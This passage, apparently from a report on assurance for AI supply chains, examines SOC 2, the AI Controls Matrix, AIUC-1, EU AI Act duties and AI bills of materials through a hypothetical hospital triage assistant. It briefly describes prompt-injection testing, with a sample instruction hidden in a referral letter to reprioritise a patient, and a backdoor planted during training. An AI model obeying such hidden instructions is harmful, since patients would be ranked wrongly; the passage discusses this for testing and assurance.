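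The AICPA followed with a second proposal in November. O'Bannon (2026), in *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*, reports that it would update the rules for how a company describes its system in its SOC 2 report. These rules determine what a customer learns about the supply chain, though they don't set a standard for the controls. The present rules already require managers to describe significant incidents, the controls they expect carved-out suppliers and customers to have and, in a Type II report, significant changes during the period.

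The details of this second draft came out later than those of the first, so Fitzgerald, writing on 11 November, could only advise companies to check their descriptions against it once the details were available. For AI supply chains, the most useful change would be a requirement to name each model, its version and the host that runs it. The hospital could then at least see whether the software firm's report and the host's report cover the same model. Requiring hosts to treat a change in precision as a significant change would also help, although customers would read about the change months afterwards.

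### The AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation best known for its guidance on cloud computing, has tried to deal with the problem of mismatched lists. Its AI Controls Matrix is a large spreadsheet of controls for AI systems. The first version, from July 2025, has 243 controls in 18 areas, among them identity management, supply chains and the security of models. For each control, the Alliance indicates who would normally be responsible for it, and it gives separate guidance to five kinds of organisation:

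- A cloud provider supplies the computing infrastructure.
- A model provider trains the model and releases it.
- An orchestrated service provider connects models to data, tools and applications.
- An application provider builds the product that people use.
- An AI customer uses that product in its work.

One control requires an independent assessment against relevant standards at least once a year. It applies to all five roles, but an assessor would examine different things for each role. For the triage assistant, the work might divide as follows.

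| Role | Organisation | What an independent assessor would examine |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Host | Data centres, machines and access to them |
| Model provider | Developer | Training, tests before release and protection of the weights |
| Orchestrated service provider | Host | The service that passes requests to the model, and changes to it |
| Application provider | Software firm | The cut-off of 0.70, the prompt and tests on patient records |
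| AI customer | Hospital | How nurses use the scores, overrule them and report harm |

The host appears twice because it owns the machines and also sells access to the model. If the host's assessor looked only at its data centres, the hospital would see an empty row for the orchestrated service, where the precision change happened. With ordinary SOC 2 reports, the hospital would have to work this out from three documents written in different terms.

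Even with a full set of rows, the hospital would still have some work to do, because the control requires each organisation to have an assessment but doesn't require the five assessors to use the same tests or examine the same version of the model. They could all finish their work without anyone testing the assembled assistant. The matrix is most useful as a shared index. The software firm and the host can refer to the same numbered control when they agree on who tests changes, and an auditor at either company can check that agreement.

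Auditors can use the matrix alongside SOC 2 because the AICPA allows them to test additional criteria in the same report. Some auditors already do this with the Alliance's older matrix for cloud services. If hospitals asked all their suppliers for a SOC 2 report with the same AI controls added, the reports would become easier to compare well before the AICPA's new criteria take effect.

### The STAR Registry

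The Alliance also runs the STAR (Security, Trust, Assurance and Risk) Registry, a free public database in which cloud and AI companies document their security and privacy controls. At Level 1, a company fills in the Alliance's questionnaire about its own controls. At Level 2, it needs an audit or certificate from an outside firm. The registry lists both levels, so a customer needs to check which level an entry has.

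The registry lets the hospital look up the host without being its customer, and read the host's answers to a standard set of questions without signing a confidentiality agreement. The answers are much less detailed than a SOC 2 report, and at Level 1 the host assesses itself. Entries for certificates can also be sparse, as Anthropic's is.

In June 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced that companies in the registry could also display a trustmark for AIUC-1, a newer certification scheme for AI agents.

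### How AIUC-1 tests an agent

An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps and can take actions such as sending a message or changing a record. The triage assistant only returns a score, so it is barely an agent. If the software firm let the assistant order blood tests and move patients up the queue by itself, a mistake could have consequences before a nurse saw it.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents, developed AIUC-1 to assess them. *What is AIUC-1* (Sigman, 2026) describes six areas of assessment: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. The assessment covers a particular agent in use, not the whole organisation.

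The process usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC first looks for gaps in the client's policies and safeguards and works with the client to fix them. It then attacks the agent to test for invented facts, data leaks, harmful output, unsafe tool use, and vulnerability to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the agent will read. For example, a tester might put "move this patient to the front" into a scanned referral letter and check whether the agent follows the instruction. Finally, an auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard.

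Certified companies must undergo new adversarial tests every quarter and a review of their operational, legal and technical controls every year, according to the Cloud Security Alliance.

These tests have an advantage over stacked SOC 2 reports because they test every supplier's part of the system together, with none carved out. A tester's referral letter to the triage assistant passes through the software firm's prompt, the host's machines and the developer's weights, just as a real one would. The tester can see how the combination behaves without needing anyone's trade secrets.

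Quarterly tests are also more frequent than yearly audits, but the host could still lower the precision the day after a test and leave the agent running that way for almost three months before the next one. An agent could resist every prompt injection and still score a patient with chest pain slightly too low, so the tests would have to include realistic patients with known levels of urgency. If the agent failed, AIUC could tell the software firm what had gone wrong but might not be able to determine whether the host or the developer had caused it.

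### The joint offering with the AICPA

In October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint certification. The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026), The Professions Cloud's guide for accounting firms. The certification is still in a pilot phase, and the Journal of Accountancy, which the AICPA publishes, expects a full launch in early 2027.

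Combining the two makes sense in principle, because a SOC 2 auditor can establish that the software firm approves its changes properly, and an AIUC-1 tester can find out what the agent does after a change. The result would have to identify the model, the host and the date of the last test to be useful to the hospital. It should also state which suppliers' controls the SOC 2 auditor left out, because a customer who sees one certificate could easily assume it covers everything.

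### Who profits from AIUC-1

Most public descriptions of AIUC-1 come from organisations with an interest in its success. Sigman works for Schellman, the first accredited AIUC-1 auditor, and the Cloud Security Alliance republished his article. The Alliance is a technical contributor to the standard and now displays the trustmark in its registry.

AIUC has the largest stake because it developed the standard, helps clients prepare for the audit, runs the tests and sells insurance for AI agents. An ISO/IEC 42001 certifier could not combine these roles so freely. AIUC-1 has a separate auditor at the end, which is a real safeguard, but that auditor works from test results that AIUC produced after helping the client improve.

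The insurance could make AIUC stricter, because a lenient test costs it money if it certifies a dangerous agent and then has to pay for the damage. This incentive is strongest when AIUC bears much of the loss itself, but insurers often pass risk on to other companies. It also applies only to harms that the policy covers, and a patient who waits two hours longer than necessary might never make a claim. AIUC also has a reason to be lenient, since each additional agent it certifies could bring it another insurance customer.

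AIUC-1 gives auditors another service to sell. Schellman also sells SOC reports and ISO certifications. Sensiba, which has provisional accreditation for AIUC-1, offers SOC 2 and several ISO standards too, and suggests that companies can pursue ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 in parallel. Clients may well save money by reusing evidence. AIUC itself also appears to accredit AIUC-1 auditors, whereas separate bodies such as UKAS accredit ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers.

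KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, has had its own AI agent certified under AIUC-1 and is joining the consortium that helps shape the standard. AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani said the certification opened the door to "a broader assurance relationship". The AICPA would be promoting a product that its own members could sell.

Some of the people involved do have reasons to want demanding tests. KPMG says the consortium has more than 250 security leaders from large companies, many of which presumably buy agents as well as sell them. The best evidence in favour of AIUC-1 would be published failure rates for agents' first and later tests.

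### Fast reports and the profession's reply

The AICPA's involvement gives AIUC-1 some of SOC 2's reputation, but that reputation is being questioned. According to the Journal of Accountancy, accountants have warned that a push for "fast and easy" SOC reports in high volumes may harm quality and objectivity. They worry that some auditors approve template policies and near-identical system descriptions without much testing.

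The market rewards speed. Compliance platforms sell software that supplies policies and gathers evidence automatically, and one of them, Secureframe, offers to get companies "SOC 2 compliant in weeks, not months". The company under audit chooses and pays the auditor, and the customers who rely on the report have no say in the choice. The company often needs the report to close a sale, so it has little reason to prefer a slow, inquisitive auditor.

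Similar reports can still be good ones. Hundreds of small software firms rent the same cloud services and use the same tools to manage passwords, so they probably have similar controls. Collecting evidence automatically can even be better than sampling, since software can check every account instead of 25. Templates are a problem when the description doesn't match the company, or when the auditor copies a conclusion without doing the test.

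The profession has responded mainly through peer review and its independence rules. Accounting firms that do this work already undergo peer review, normally every three years, in which other accountants inspect some of their engagements. *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, in the Journal of Accountancy, describes new guidance under which reviewers should look for the risks of high-volume SOC 2 work. The AICPA's ethics committee has also clarified the independence rules for these engagements, effective 15 June 2026.

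Both measures are sensible, and peer reviewers can see the auditor's working papers, which customers can't. But a firm could issue many weak reports in the three years between reviews, and the reviewers belong to the same profession. Neither measure changes who pays for the audit. The critics haven't shown how common poor reports are. The AICPA would do much to settle that question by publishing how many SOC 2 engagements fail peer review each year, and why.

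In the meantime, a hospital should ask for the auditor's latest peer review result and look for the triage assistant in the report's system description. If the description would suit any software company, or the tests cover neither the model nor its urgency scores, a clean opinion gives the hospital little reason to trust the rankings.

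## The EU AI Act: legal duties along the chain and the standards meant to support them

Companies get ISO certificates and SOC 2 reports mostly because customers ask for them, but the EU AI Act makes some checks and disclosures compulsory. The Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. The heaviest duties concern high-risk systems, including AI for hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT models, which can perform many tasks.

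The hospital's assistant would count as high-risk because Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes the triage of emergency patients. The assistant is probably also a medical device, and AI in medical devices and other products already subject to EU safety law can be high-risk under a separate list in Annex I.

### The new dates

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Days earlier, the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*). They now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product laws in Annex I. Lawmakers blamed late standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

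The triage assistant falls into both groups. The amended Act requires such a system to go through the assessment procedure for medical devices, but doesn't appear to settle which date applies. A cautious software firm would prepare for the earlier date.

If the firm sells its first copy before the duties start, it can keep selling the same design without complying until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. It's unclear whether a host's change of precision would count as a change to the software firm's design.

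General-purpose models are on a different timetable. Their developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission can enforce the rules for the most advanced models. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Therefore, in December 2026, the developer of a newer model already owes the software firm information, but the firm's duties to the hospital haven't begun.

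### Provider and deployer

The Act's "provider" is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. For the triage assistant, that is the software firm, even though it did not train a model. The firm must manage risks, keep technical documentation and logs, run a quality management system, put the assistant through a conformity assessment before selling it, and monitor it afterwards. The assistant must perform consistently throughout its life, so the firm is legally responsible for dealing with a 0.04 drop in the urgency scores, even though the host caused it.

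The hospital is the deployer. As Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out, it must follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to trained people with the authority to act, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the hospital has reason to think the assistant presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the assistant and tell the firm and the authorities.

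Public hospitals, and private ones that provide a public service, must also assess how an Annex III system will affect fundamental rights before they first use it. In similar cases they can rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider, but they must update it if circumstances change. Few other provisions of the Act let a customer reuse another company's work.

### When a customer becomes the provider

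A hospital can become a provider without writing any software. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, any company takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

If the hospital dropped the triage assistant and had nurses paste their notes into a general-purpose chatbot to rank patients, the hospital would become the provider of a high-risk system. The chatbot's maker would have to help it comply by supplying technical documentation, describing known limitations and failure modes, and giving it targeted access for testing. The maker would not have this duty if it had clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one, and a sentence in the terms of use might be enough to do that.

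Smaller changes are harder to classify. After the patient's long wait, the hospital might lower the cut-off to 0.66 on its own to try to correct a fault it didn't cause. A modification is substantial if the provider didn't foresee it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. If the firm's instructions let hospitals choose a cut-off between 0.60 and 0.80, the hospital would remain a deployer. If the instructions fix the cut-off at 0.70, the change could make the hospital a provider.

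### Written agreements with suppliers

Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system and each company that supplies a part of it must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The rule covers models, tools, services, components and processes, so the software firm needs such an agreement with its cloud host. The Act doesn't list the terms, but the AI Office, part of the Commission, may publish voluntary model terms.

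*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) sets out what an agreement might contain. For example, a supplier could help the provider meet the accuracy requirement by explaining how performance varies over time and what might make it deteriorate. The paper distinguishes information that a supplier sends unprompted from information that a customer requests. The host would have to tell the software firm about a change of precision, because the firm can't ask about a change it hasn't heard of. During an investigation, the firm could ask the host for particular logs.

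The rule is harder to apply when a supplier has suppliers of its own. The software firm has a contract with the host but none with the developer. Read literally, Article 25(4) calls for a direct agreement with each supplier, and Schnurr points out that a provider can't make one with a company it can't identify. Schnurr proposes that each company deal with its own contract partners, who would collect information from companies further up the chain.

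This would be much easier to run, but Schnurr would also limit the legal duty to suppliers with a direct contract for the high-risk system. The developer would then have no duty to the firm under Article 25. The host would have to get the developer's information through its own contract, and Schnurr acknowledges that the Act largely does not address such arrangements. Large suppliers would benefit from this reading. The paper comes from CERRE, a think tank, and several of its members, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, gave support or input.

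The Digital Omnibus made breaches of these duties punishable. MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* describes this change as part of a provisional deal to extend cooperation duties to developers of general-purpose models. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (or lower, for smaller companies).

The new rule on fines refers to the obligations of "providers and operators". The developer of a general-purpose model is a provider, but the Act's definition of "operator" doesn't mention companies that supply only a service or component. A host that only runs someone else's model may therefore be neither. If so, the authorities could more easily fine the small software firm than the large cloud company for a missing agreement.

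The Commission could clarify this in the guidelines on Articles 25 and 26 that the amended Act requires it to issue. The Act sets no deadline for them, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

### Trade secrets and open-source parts

Article 25 protects trade secrets and confidential business information when an original provider has to help a new one. The clause with this protection mentions paragraphs 2 and 3 of the article but not paragraph 4, which requires written agreements with suppliers. Under Recital 88, part of the Act's preamble, sharing information should not compromise suppliers' trade secrets, as Schnurr notes. Recitals guide how courts read a law but don't create rights by themselves, so a supplier that refuses to share information has a weaker argument than if the clause also covered paragraph 4.

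None of these provisions sets a rule for information that is both secret and necessary. In the triage case, the host could announce a change of precision without revealing how its software works, so secrecy would be a poor excuse for not announcing it. Descriptions of security weaknesses are more difficult. Schnurr suggests giving such material to a regulator or a trusted third party, who would check it on the customer's behalf. Companies can already arrange for a third party by contract, but sending the material to a regulator instead of the customer would need new guidance, because Article 25(4) creates a duty towards the customer.

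Suppliers of free, open-source tools and components don't need written agreements. Otherwise, a volunteer who published a small data-cleaning tool might have to negotiate with every medical software company that used it. The exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models.

Developers of open-source general-purpose models have a separate exemption from the duty to prepare documentation if they publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. They must still publish a summary of their training data and have a copyright policy. The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones.

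The two exemptions don't fit together well. Article 25(4) still calls for an agreement with the developer of an open model, although a firm that downloads the model may never have any contact with that developer. But the firm could run the weights itself at whatever precision it had tested, which would be more useful to it than the agreement.

### What model developers must disclose

A developer's duty to inform companies further along the chain doesn't depend on a contract with them. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their own systems. The documentation must be current, explain the model's capabilities and limitations, and enable those companies to meet their own legal duties. This requirement is subject to the protection of trade secrets. Developers must also keep fuller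 documentation, including evaluation results, for the AI Office and national authorities.

The Act sets out the minimum contents in two annexes. The one for downstream companies is *Annex XII*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, combines the two lists in a Model Documentation Form, which marks the intended readers of each entry. The entries divide broadly as follows.

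| Information | Intended readers |
|---|---|
| Name, release date, licence and ways of obtaining the model | Downstream companies and authorities |
| Acceptable uses and the kinds of system the model suits | Downstream companies and authorities |
| Types and maximum size of inputs and outputs | Downstream companies and authorities |
| Type and origin of the training data, and how the developer curated it | Downstream companies and authorities |
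| Amount of training data and checks for bias in it | AI Office and national authorities |
| Training methods and main design choices | AI Office and national authorities |
| Computing power and energy used | AI Office and national authorities |

For some quantities, such as the size of the model, the AI Office gets a more exact figure than other readers.

Developers that sign the Code agree to give downstream companies the part of the form meant for them, and normally to answer their requests for further necessary information within 14 days. The developer keeps the part meant for authorities until the AI Office asks for it. National authorities request it through the AI Office, and should do so only when they need it for a specific task, such as supervising a high-risk system built on the model. The Commission reports that most developers of the most advanced models have signed the Code.

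The form gives small companies information they could rarely negotiate for themselves. But the legal minimum doesn't include the model's error rate on emergency patients or the precision at which a host runs it, so the developer's form could still be accurate after the host's change on Monday night.

The change wouldn't make the host responsible for its modified version either. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company modifying a general-purpose model becomes its provider only in exceptional cases. The Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold of one third of the computing power used to train the original model, and lowering the precision of the weights normally takes far less.

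### Harmonised standards

The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but doesn't define that level for triage. Much of the technical detail will come from CEN and CENELEC, two European bodies that write standards at the Commission's request.

A finished standard gains legal force when the EU's Official Journal publishes a reference to it. It then creates a presumption of conformity, so authorities must assume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers, unless they can show otherwise. Companies can comply in other ways, but they must then show that their methods are good enough.

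Only one standard for the Act seems to have reached this stage by early December 2026. EN 18286 (prEN 18286 in draft) covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires of high-risk providers. Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* lists the standard as adopted on 12 July 2026 and in force from 14 October. The Commission announced the Official Journal reference on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

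At the end of July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) already called EN 18286 the first harmonised standard for the Act, but a company that followed the standard in August still had no presumption of conformity.

The wider set will include standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging. Their absence affects whether manufacturers can skip an outside assessment. Some product laws allow this if manufacturers follow harmonised standards. For products containing high-risk AI, the amended Act allows it only if standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, cover all the technical requirements for the AI. EN 18286 covers management, so following it alone isn't enough to skip the assessment.

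The standards bodies' way of working is also in dispute. On 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). This matters to hospitals because the standards will influence what their suppliers test and record.

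### EN 18286 and ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 both require policies, assigned responsibilities and records, so a company certified to the first can reuse some of its work for the second. But under ISO/IEC 42001 a company chooses its scope and objectives, while EN 18286 is based on a provider's legal duties, so the provider can't choose to leave out a high-risk system. CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, on the 2025 draft, explains that "quality" in this standard means complying with the law and protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas an ordinary quality standard focuses on customer satisfaction.

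Whatever objectives the triage firm sets for itself, Article 17 requires it to have procedures for testing the assistant before, during and after development, monitoring it in use and reporting serious incidents.

The ISO certificate doesn't prove compliance, because ISO/IEC 42001 isn't a harmonised standard under the Act and following it creates no presumption of conformity. The certificate may still be useful evidence that a company keeps good records. The presumption created by EN 18286 covers only quality management, so the firm could follow that standard and still have to show separately that its urgency scores are accurate.

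The Act doesn't always require an outsider to check compliance. A triage assistant that is a medical device would normally go to a notified body, an outside organisation designated by a government to assess products. For most other Annex III systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, the provider assesses itself. A customer who sees a CE mark, the EU's sign of conformity, on a high-risk AI system should therefore ask who did the assessment.

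### The triage assistant's duties, layer by layer

Suppose that the hospital is in the EU, the high-risk duties have started and the model is a general-purpose one.

| Organisation | Role under the Act | What it owes others |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Provider of a general-purpose model | Documentation for the software firm, and more for authorities on request |
| Host | Supplier of a service used in a high-risk system | Whatever its written agreement with the software firm specifies |
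| Software firm | Provider of the high-risk system | Instructions for the hospital and technical documentation for the assessor |
| Hospital | Deployer | Warnings to the firm and authorities, and notice to patients that it uses the assistant |

When the host lowers the precision on Monday night, the developer doesn't break any rule, because its documentation still describes the original weights correctly. The host breaks its agreement only if the agreement requires notice of such changes.

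If the agreement doesn't cover changes, the firm could argue that it falls short of Article 25(4), since the firm can't keep the assistant's performance consistent without being told about changes. The host could reply that the firm can measure the scores itself. Both arguments have merit. Daily checks would catch the drop on Tuesday, but advance notice would let the firm adjust the cut-off before any patient waited too long.

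The software firm is in the weakest position. It must keep the assistant accurate and monitor it in use, so it may be in breach as soon as urgent patients start to fall below the cut-off, whereas the hospital has to act once it has reason to suspect a risk. Under the Act, the software firm bears most of the responsibility, even though it may be the smallest company in the chain and depends on a contract with one of the largest for access to the facts.

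### Duplicated duties and small buyers

Part of the Digital Omnibus responds to industry complaints about the cost of complying, especially where the AI Act overlaps with product law. A medical device company, for example, already has a quality management system, a risk assessment and a notified body, and may add AI risks to its existing systems instead of building new ones. The Commission must also request standards that serve both sets of laws and publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on avoiding duplication.

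By the following day, the Commission must also specify where product law gives equal or better protection, so that the corresponding AI Act duties can be reduced. Article 25 is among the provisions it may limit. Removing duplicate risk-management paperwork would do little harm, but if Article 25 were limited, the triage firm could lose its legal claim to an agreement with the host, unless medical device law gave it an equally strong one.

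Suppliers also complain that thousands of customers may each send them a different list of questions. Schnurr warns that many broad requests could delay the legitimate ones, and that some suppliers may stop serving high-risk customers. Schnurr would limit requests to information needed for a specific legal duty, and allow more requests when a component has a large influence on the system's risks. Under this proposal, the triage firm could ask a lot about the model and very little about its email service.

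Contracts alone may not protect customers. Reed and colleagues, whose work Microsoft also funded, argue that knowledge of risks stays with the companies further up the chain, probably to protect commercial confidentiality. A small buyer may therefore not know what to ask for, and even if it does, a host that offers only standard terms can refuse. Article 25(4) gives the firm a legal argument, but taking a cloud company to court could cost more than the triage assistant earns.

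A standard notice of changes would help with both problems. The host could send every customer with a high-risk use the same dated notice of any change that might alter a model's output, including changes to the model's precision. Notifying 5,000 customers would cost little more than notifying one, and the notice would reveal no trade secrets. The AI Office could include this duty in its model contract terms. Because those terms are voluntary, the Commission's guidelines should also state that such notices count as necessary information under Article 25(4).

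## Bills of materials: recording what an AI system is made of

When a host changes a model, a notice helps only those customers who know which of their products use that model. Software companies track the components of their products with a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the packages in a product, with their versions and suppliers. When someone finds a security hole in a package, a company can quickly search its lists for the products that contain it.

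An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) adds models and datasets to the software list, which is still needed because an AI system also contains a great deal of ordinary software.

### What the list records

A programmer can read a package's source code to learn what it does. Reading a model's weights won't tell anyone how it will rank a patient. An AIBOM therefore concentrates on where the model came from and how the developer made it. It can include:

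- the model's name and version, the company that trained it and the company that supplied it
- a fingerprint of the weights, or hash, which is a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the file
- the training data, its sources and whether it contains personal information
- the parent model, if the developer fine-tuned (further trained) an existing one
- the licences for the model and the data
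- the software that the model needs in order to run

Companies mostly exchange these lists in either SPDX, a Linux Foundation format, or CycloneDX, a format from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025) is the official standard for CycloneDX 1.7. OWASP CycloneDX said it planned to release version 2.0 in autumn 2026 and expected Ecma to approve it in December. SPDX 3.0 is a draft international standard at ISO (2026).

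CycloneDX lists a model as a component and attaches a model card that records its datasets, test results and limitations. SPDX has an AI profile for models and a separate profile for datasets, and it links models to datasets through labelled relationships such as "trained on". The SPDX AI Working Group's example records a model's field of use, settings, test score and energy consumption.

CycloneDX 1.7 can also describe hosted services like the one the triage firm uses. SPDX is adding a service profile in version 3.1 (Bennet, 2026) and published a first candidate for testing in January (SPDX, 2026). Either format could describe the triage assistant, but a hospital that receives both kinds of list needs software that can match their fields.

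### An entry for the triage assistant

A real entry would be a block of code. In plain words, the software firm's entry for the model behind its urgency scores might look like this.

| Field | What the software firm can write |
|---|---|
| Name | Example Model 2 |
| Manufacturer | The model developer |
| Supplier | The cloud host |
| Version | "example-model-2", as in the host's catalogue; exact release unknown |
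| Fingerprint of the weights | Unknown, because the firm never receives the file |
| Precision of the weights | Unknown, because the host hasn't disclosed it |
| Training data | A general description from the developer; names and versions of datasets unknown |
| Parent model and fine-tuning | Unknown, because the developer treats them as trade secrets |
| Licence | The host's commercial terms |
| Software dependencies | Complete for the firm's own code; unknown for the host's |
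| Test results | The firm's tests on old patient records |

This entry stays the same after the host lowers the model's precision on Monday night, because the model's name in the host's catalogue hasn't changed and the firm didn't know the old fingerprint or precision.

The host could easily fill both gaps by publishing its own AIBOM with a fingerprint and updating it after each change. A program at the software firm could then compare Tuesday's file with Monday's and alert the firm if they differed. The alert wouldn't show whether the change mattered, since a harmless edit also produces a new fingerprint, but the firm would know to rerun its tests.

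An open model makes this much easier. OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* gives the example of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B model, which is available as several files with different precisions. Each file can have its own entry and identifier, so a firm that ran one itself could list exactly which file it had tested.

### What governments ask for

In March 2026, cybersecurity agencies from eight countries, including Australia, Japan, the UK and the US, issued joint guidance on AI supply chains, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (New Zealand's NCSC and partners, 2026). It expands an earlier Australian publication. The agencies advise organisations to "require and maintain" an AIBOM and a software bill of materials, or equivalent documents. They also want contracts to divide security responsibilities, and they want direct and third-party suppliers to report incidents. The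 guidance suggests questions for vendors, such as how they know nobody has tampered with a model, but doesn't specify which fields an AIBOM should contain.

Two months later, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of "minimum elements" for an AI bill of materials. Its 50 elements fall into seven groups, which cover the bill itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. If the person compiling the bill can't get a model's version or compute its fingerprint, they should write "unknown" rather than leave a blank, so that the hospital can see what to ask about.

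The elements reflect the agencies' interest in cybersecurity. The performance group covers security measures and operational figures such as uptime and response time, but no element specifically addresses a model's accuracy at its task. The triage firm could complete the list without reporting how often the assistant misses an urgent patient.

Friedman and Leiserson (2026) argue in *Driving AI Transparency* that the G7 elements are hard to treat as a minimum because they aren't mandatory. They also find some elements, such as "security controls", too open-ended for different companies to fill in consistently. Friedman led earlier US government work on software bills of materials, which have had a firmer baseline since 2021. That baseline is still developing, and CISA published its *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) in July.

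Friedman and Leiserson propose 21 fields about models and datasets as a starting point for discussion. They acknowledge that makers of the most widely used models often keep the origin of their training data secret. They would still include fields for it, so that customers can see what is missing and press suppliers to provide it. This seems right for the triage firm, which could show its host a list of unknowns and ask for two of them, the fingerprint and the precision, neither of which is a trade secret.

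### How complete the lists are

The largest measurement so far is *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026), which covers 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The study used an OWASP tool to turn each model's public page into an AIBOM and score the AIBOM's completeness out of 100. The average was 54, and no model scored above 69.

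The basic fields were nearly always present, but only 39 per cent of the files named any training data, 17 per cent described technical limitations and 10 per cent included a safety assessment. Almost every file had a description, but only 211 contained more than placeholder text, which a buyer checking only for empty fields would have missed.

No file contained an intended use or a performance metric, but Hugging Face pages can include evaluation results, so the tool probably missed some. Any content in a field also counts toward the score, even if it is false. These models all have public pages, and a proprietary model with less documentation would probably score lower.

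There is less evidence on accuracy. *AIGen* (2026) describes a tool that uses a language model to write AIBOM entries from a project's records. In a test on eight open-source projects, 59 per cent of the 124 fields it produced were free of errors and another 32 per cent had minor omissions. The sample is small, and the tool had access to each project's training scripts, while the triage firm doesn't have those for its model. Nobody seems to have checked a large sample of the AIBOMs that vendors give their customers.

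### The scale of the software underneath

In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) measured how much software an AI system can depend on. They chose 48 open-source projects, all with documented use in production, that together do every job from collecting data to running a finished model.

The 48 projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, meaning packages that they need in order to work. Those packages need others, which brings the total to 11,508 packages. Together they contain about 392 million lines of code, of which about 83 million are in the 48 projects themselves. A company that deliberately chose these projects would therefore also take on nearly four lines of other code for every line it chose.

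There may be no company that runs all 48 projects, so the total is an illustration rather than an average. It also omits some software, such as graphics chip drivers. But it shows that nobody could keep such a list by hand, and that even a perfect list of the triage firm's own packages would cover only part of the code behind an urgency score.

### Four gaps

Cesarano and Monperrus argue that the usual methods for tracking software fail for AI in four ways.

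They call the first problem verifiability. With ordinary software, an outsider can often rebuild a program from its source code and check that the result has the same fingerprint. But two training runs with the same code and data produce different weights, partly because chips don't always do their arithmetic in the same order. If an attacker broke into a developer's training cluster and planted a hidden trigger in the model, the finished file could still have a valid fingerprint and signatures. New Zealand's NCSC and its partners similarly warn that a matching fingerprint doesn't rule out tampering with a dataset before publication.

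Lowering the precision of the weights after training is usually repeatable, so an auditor with the original weights and the host's settings could repeat the conversion and compare fingerprints. A match would confirm what the host had done, but not whether the new version ranked patients well.

The versioning gap arises because parts of an AI system depend on each other in ways that nobody records. The triage firm's cut-off of 0.70 works with the model at full precision, but an ordinary AIBOM wouldn't include that dependency. Cesarano and Monperrus describe a company that has tuned its prompts and filters to a provider's hosted model. If the provider replaces the model, the company can restore its old prompts but not the old model. Cesarano and Monperrus propose something like a lockfile, which programmers use to fix the exact version of every package in a program. For a hosted model, the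 lockfile would work only if the host agreed to keep the old version running.

Observability means noticing a change and finding its cause. When a part doesn't fit, an AI system may go on giving plausible but worse answers, where ordinary software would often crash. In one of the study's examples, a system that searches documents before answering gets worse during a fortnight in which its owner rebuilds the search index, tightens a filter and edits the prompt. Response times and error rates look normal, and nobody can tell which change was responsible. Labelling every answer with the versions of the parts that produced it would solve this. Regular tests could also have caught the fall in urgency scores, but such a label would have pointed to the host.

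Finally, traceability means being able to follow a component to everything made from it. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion captioned images. It recommended withdrawing models trained on the dataset where feasible, but no software connected the dataset to all the models derived from it. AIBOMs would have helped only if every such model had one and they all identified LAION-5B in the same way. Friedman and Leiserson note that even dataset names can be a problem, because people shorten them or use nicknames.

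### Audit trails across companies

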